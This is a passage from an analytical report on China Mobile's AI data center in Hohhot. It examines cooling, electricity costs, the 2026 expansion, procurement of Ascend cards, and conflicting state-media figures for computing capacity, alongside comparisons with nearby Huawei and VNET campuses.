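Many centers probably lack customers, especially in the west. Guo Jin puts western China's share of AI computing power at 32.6 percent and its share of demand at 11 percent. Hohhot belongs to the west in these statistics, but the center's link to Beijing and its state-owned operator give it better access to customers than a typical local project has.

Official sources largely acknowledge the problem. CAICT says that use varies widely and singles out centers built by local governments or state-owned platforms. Banyuetan's *算力供给* (2026), from a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Communist Party's propaganda department, describes a shortage alongside idle capacity. Huxiu reports that the NDRC has tightened its rules on new large data centers, and the government is connecting existing ones to a national computing network.

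Horinger has its own trading platform for matching spare capacity with customers. Xinhua reported that it had handled 126 million yuan of sales by June 2026 and that its manager expected 300 million for the full year. Two months later, Inner Mongolia Daily put the total since launch at 127 million yuan from 98 deals. Unless that figure was out of date, trading had almost stopped. China Mobile can also sell directly to customers, so slow trading on the platform doesn't necessarily mean that machines at its center are idle.

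### Cooling and electricity

The center cools its AI servers with cold plates, which are metal plates that sit directly on the hottest chips. Liquid flows through channels in the plates, absorbs the heat and carries it to equipment that releases it outside. Liquid removes heat much better than air, so engineers can pack more cards into a rack, but fans still cool the other components.

Li Chenggui, the deputy general manager, says the center's PUE is "as low as" 1.15. PUE is the total electricity a data center uses divided by what its computers use, so at 1.15, cooling and other overheads add 15 percent to the computers' consumption. The wording suggests a best value, which may be lower than the annual average. Shenzhou Kuntai advertises the same 1.15 for its liquid-cooled racks, so the figure could also have come from an equipment specification. A PUE of 1.15 is plausible for a cold site,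 and Inner Mongolia Daily reports an average below 1.2 for all data centers in Hohhot.

The campus is also trying to use waste heat from a power plant for cooling. Inner Mongolia Daily reports that this saved 560,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 3,511 tonnes of water after one building, B02, went into service. The electricity saved is only about 0.3 percent of what the AI center is likely to use in a year.

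Renewable power makes a larger difference to emissions. Xinhua reported in June 2026 that local data centers get 86 percent of their power from renewable sources, and Yicai puts the share at 88 percent for the center's expansion project. No separate figure is available for the original center. Guo says the original center has a direct green-power supply, presumably from the cluster's 360-megawatt wind and solar project. At a typical average output of 30 percent of capacity, that project would generate about 950 million kilowatt-hours a year. This is plenty for China Mobile's center, but Huawei's site alone could use 1.5 billion. The high share for the whole cluster must therefore depend heavily on renewable power bought through the grid.

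Li also describes plans to run more training when solar power is abundant and to move offline inference to windy nights. This cuts emissions only if some work can wait and the center has free cards at those hours, so a completely full center could shift little of its load.

In People's Daily's *呼和浩特深耕绿色算力新赛道* (2026), Li says that cheap power and the cool climate save nearly 50 million yuan a year on electricity. If each of the 20,000 cards accounts for 1 kilowatt, including its share of the server and network, the computers use 175 million kilowatt-hours a year, and the whole center uses about 200 million at a PUE of 1.15. The saving is then about 0.25 yuan per kilowatt-hour. With power at 0.35 yuan in Hohhot, this implies a price at the other site of about 0.60 yuan if its PUE is the same, or about 0.53 yuan if its PUE is 1.3.

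That is much more plausible than the saving of 0.5 yuan implied by Inner Mongolia Daily, which gives the same total for ten thousand cards. The newspapers may have applied one estimate to clusters of different sizes. Li's figure also depends on how heavily the cards are used. If many were idle and average power use fell by half, the center would also need to save an implausible 0.5 yuan to reach 50 million, unless his total includes the new buildings.

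## The 2026 expansion and its conflicting capacity figures

In the fall of 2026, the state-owned China Construction Third Engineering Bureau finished two new buildings on the campus, B25 and B27, under a 2.7 billion yuan contract. Yicai reported the completion on October 12, citing Inner Mongolia Daily, and described the buildings as an expansion of the AI center. The buildings have about 44,500 square meters of floor space and 120 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity available to the computers, not counting cooling.

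Yicai and Securities Times report that total computing power will be 20,100 P once the project is in operation, including 16,700 P for AI. The AI figure is exactly 10,000 P more than the 6,700 P announced in 2024, so China Mobile probably planned the expansion to add 10,000 P.

The AI center needs more than finished buildings to operate. The contract comes to about 60,000 yuan per square meter, far too much for an empty building, so it must include power and cooling equipment. It almost certainly excludes the chips. China Mobile was paying around 333,000 yuan per AI card in 2026, so the whole 2.7 billion yuan would buy only about 8,000 cards, with nothing left for the buildings.

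Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers in a building at Huawei's site in the same cluster. One building there passed a completion filing around September 23 and should be running in late December. By the same rule, B25 and B27 would start up around January 2027.

### Orders for new cards

China Mobile began buying equipment for the expansion before the buildings were finished. In July 2026 it invited bids for 3,840 cards in 480 compute nodes, as the telecom news site C114 reported in *中国移动人工智能超节点设备集采，规模为3840卡* (2026). The cards come in supernodes, groups of servers linked fast enough for dozens or hundreds of cards to work almost as one machine. The tender combined the Hohhot expansion with a supplementary purchase for the whole company, so some of the cards may be for other sites.

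The technology news site 快科技 listed the winning bidders in *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026):

| Bidder | Lot | Cards | Bid before tax (million yuan) | Yuan per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yangtze Computing | 1 | 1,920 | 621 | 323,000 |
| Powerleader | 1 | 768 | 248 | 323,000 |
| Kunlun Technology | 2 | 768 | 283 | 368,000 |
| Huakun Zhenyu | 2 | 384 | 142 | 370,000 |

The amount of the largest award is well supported. Securities Times' *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目* reports more than 700 million yuan with tax, which matches 621 million plus 13 percent value-added tax. Cards in the second lot cost about 14 percent more, so the two lots probably have different specifications. One lot could be for Hohhot and the other for the rest of the company, though C114 doesn't report such a split.

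快科技 reports that all the equipment uses Huawei's Ascend chips and is going to the Hohhot campus. Its total of just over 10,000 cards includes 6,208 bought in April for 2.06 billion yuan, which it implies are also for Hohhot. Their destination is less certain, because Securities Times describes the April tender as a company-wide purchase.

The chip model is probably the Ascend 910C. All four awards divide evenly into units of 384 cards, the size of Huawei's 910C supernode, and China Mobile called only a later tender "new-generation". A 910C does about 800 trillion operations a second at dense FP16, so the 3,840 cards would add about 3,100 P, and the two purchases together about 8,000 P. Adding the full 10,000 P would take 12,500 cards, so China Mobile would need more even if every card from both purchases went to Hohhot.

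China Mobile has since ordered far more cards, but for the company as a whole. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) reports a purchase of 20,480 new-generation cards for 11.6 to 11.7 billion yuan, with delivery in 30 days. In late November China Mobile announced a second batch of 52,160 cards, according to Securities Times' *运营商智算集采放量* (2026). *中国移动、中国电信相继启动大规模超节点集采* (2026), in the financial magazine Caixin, describes such purchases as securing equipment for later construction. Hohhot is an obvious destination for some of these cards because it has two new buildings to fill, but its share is unknown.

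### Four capacity figures

State media published four descriptions of the site's computing power between June and December 2026. The last column of the table shows each figure divided by 20,000, the only card count available.

| Date | Source | Scope | Cards | Computing power | Trillion operations a second per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 22 | Xinhua | The center, in service | About 20,000 | 6,700 P | 335 |
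| August 22 | Inner Mongolia Daily | The campus, already reached | Not given | 20,100 P | 1,005 |
| October 12 | Yicai, Securities Times | After the expansion opens | Not given | 20,100 P, including 16,700 P for AI | 835 (AI only) |
| December 6 | People's Daily | The center, in service | About 20,000 | Over 20,000 P | At least 1,000 |

Xinhua and People's Daily can't both be describing the same machines. They give the center the same number of cards, but in the December report each card is three times as fast. Better software could not explain the difference, because it doesn't change a card's theoretical peak.

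It is possible, but seems unlikely, that China Mobile reached 20,100 P by replacing its old cards with faster ones. 20,000 cards would have to average slightly more than an H100's performance to reach that figure, and 20,000 Ascend 910Cs would provide only 16,000 P. The company would also have had to replace nearly all its old cards in under six months. Inner Mongolia Daily published the 20,100 P figure more than a month before the tender opened for the October purchase of 20,480 cards, so that purchase probably isn't the source of the "about 20,000" count, although the numbers are close.

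A change of precision doesn't explain the difference between 6,700 P and 20,100 P either. Counting 8-bit operations could double the lower figure to 13,400 P, and counting 4-bit operations, on chips that support them, could double it again to 26,800 P. No standard change of precision triples a chip's speed, so it is probably a coincidence that 20,100 P is exactly three times 6,700 P.

The card count is more likely to be out of date. People's Daily repeats the domestic share of over 89 percent that Xinhua gave in June, but adding 10,000 Ascend cards to the original 20,000 would have raised that share to about 93 percent. The newspaper probably combined the card count and domestic share from an older description of the center with a newer total for computing power.

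That newer total of "over 20,000 P" is probably for the whole campus, since it fits the 20,100 P that Inner Mongolia Daily gives for the site, including ordinary servers. The mix-up may have started with China Mobile. Li Chenggui, the data center's deputy general manager, told People's Daily that 8 billion people each doing one calculation a second would need 80 years to match one second of the center's work. That comes to about 2.02 × 10^19 calculations, or 20,200 P, so Li's comparison must also use the larger figure.

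The campus total is also doubtful because it's the same before and after the expansion. If the campus already had 20,100 P in August, two new buildings full of AI cards should have raised it well above that. Inner Mongolia Daily most likely reported a planned total as if China Mobile had already reached it. The bid results for the 3,840 cards came out four days after the August article, so those cards can't have been running when the article was published.

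Part of the August figure could come from customers' own AI servers, if they keep any on the campus. Such servers might count toward the campus total but not the center's. They could explain a campus total far above 6,700 P in the summer, but not why the total stayed the same in October.

The non-AI part of the total is also odd. Subtracting the 16,700 P of AI computing from the 20,100 P total leaves 3,400 P for ordinary computing. Inner Mongolia Daily's August figures for all of Hohhot, 150,000 P in total and 146,000 P for AI, leave only about 4,000 P. China Mobile would then have about 85 percent of the city's ordinary computing power, which is hard to believe because China Telecom, China Unicom and several big banks also have data centers there. But the city totals are rounded, so the true remainder could be much larger.

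For the center in mid-2026, 6,700 P is the best figure because it fits the card count and the speeds of the likely chips. The 16,700 P figure is most likely a target for AI computing after the expansion. Nobody has published a card count for it.

### Room for far more cards

The electricity supply of B25 and B27 is much larger than an extra 10,000 P would need. At 1 kilowatt per card, their 120 megawatts could power 120,000 cards, while the original 20,000 cards would use only 20 megawatts.

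Newer cards need more power, so a site full of them is a better comparison. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) covers a campus that the data center company VNET runs in the neighboring city of Ulanqab, probably with Ascend 910C chips. Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 221 megawatts and its computing power at 123,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, an extra 10,000 P at FP16, equal to about 10,100 H100s, would need 18 megawatts, only 15 percent of the power available in the two buildings.

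If B25 and B27 were filled with similar equipment, they would hold about 67,000 H100-equivalents, or 66,000 P at FP16, ten times the capacity of the original center. A 910C uses around 1.5 kilowatts by Epoch AI's ratio, so 120 megawatts could run about 80,000 of them. At 333,000 yuan each, the cards would cost some 27 billion yuan, about ten times as much as the buildings.

The 10,000 P could therefore be the first phase, with most of the space left for later orders. At 1.5 kilowatts per card, the two buildings could power all 72,640 cards in China Mobile's latest company-wide purchases, though the new generation of cards may use more power. Some of the space could also go to customers' own servers, which China Mobile might not count in its AI total.

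The company has even larger plans elsewhere. A November 6 Caixin headline puts its planned 2027 investment in computing at 100 billion yuan and mentions seven gigawatt-class data centers. One gigawatt is more than eight times the IT power of B25 and B27.

### A shrinking share of Hohhot's AI computing

Hohhot's total computing power grew much faster than the center's. The city had 24,000 P in June 2024, including 21,800 P for AI, according to China Daily's *Hohhot accelerates its computing power development* (2024). By December 2026 the total was 211,000 P, more than 97 percent of it for AI.

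| Date | Hohhot's AI computing power | Share of a 6,700 P center |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 21,800 P | 31% |
| June 2026 | About 120,000 P | 5.6% |
| August 2026 | 146,000 P | 4.6% |
| December 2026 | About 205,000 P | 3.3% |

At 16,700 P, the center would have had about 8 percent of the city's total capacity in December. China Mobile could therefore more than double its AI capacity and still have a far smaller share than in 2024.

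The 31 percent is less certain than the later shares. China Daily published the city's total on June 28, 2024, the day of the center's full launch, and officials may have compiled it before all the cards were running. If the total excluded the center, the center's share was about 24 percent. All the city totals are published without their numerical precision, and if other operators report 8-bit speeds, the center's true share today is higher than the one in the table.

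Hohhot's total capacity grew by 61,000 P between August and December 2026, nine times the capacity of the original center. Huawei probably accounts for much of this growth. Epoch AI judges that a building at Huawei's site with about 40,000 H100-equivalents was operating by August 18, but a city total published that week may not have included it yet.

### Larger sites nearby

Epoch AI's estimates for other sites are useful because they don't depend mainly on operators' announcements. Its researchers study satellite images for signs that a building is running, such as spinning cooling fans, water vapor above the cooling towers and parked cars. They estimate electrical power from the cooling equipment, then calculate computing power based on the chips they think the site uses. The chips are the least certain part of the estimate because they aren't visible in satellite images.

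Epoch AI puts Huawei's site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, which is the H100's 8-bit speed, so the Huawei count is based on 8-bit performance. The figure of 6,800 H100-equivalents for China Mobile's original center is comparable only if its cards, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

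| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Size relative to the original center |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, original center | About 20 MW (at 1 kW per card) | 6,800 | 1 |
| China Mobile, planned 16,700 P | 120 MW more | 16,900 | 2.5 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 12 |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | 18 |

Huawei's site would still have almost five times the capacity of a China Mobile center with 16,700 P. 快科技 calls the Hohhot campus the largest computing node in the country, which could be true only among China Mobile's own sites. Neither Huawei nor VNET is a telecom operator, so their sites don't affect which operator-run center is the largest.

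The gap in electrical power is much smaller. B25 and B27 have about 70 percent of the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's site, so China Mobile could come close to Huawei's current computing power if it filled them with modern cards. Huawei's site will probably have more computing power by then. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028, when a building for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open.

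VNET is growing even faster. Epoch AI projects that VNET's Ulanqab campus will reach 388,000 H100-equivalents and 700 megawatts by September 2027. ByteDance may own and use the chips there, but Epoch AI labels this as speculation. The campus is outside Hohhot, so the city's totals don't include it.

The number of cards alone is a poor guide to a site's size. Inner Mongolia Daily reports that Xuanwu Zhisuan, a private company in Horinger New Area, has a 40,000-card cluster, twice as many as China Mobile's original center. But the company's general manager told People's Daily that these are rendering cards, which produce images for games and films. Such cards usually have less memory and slower links than those built for training AI models, so the cluster could still be much less useful for training a large model.
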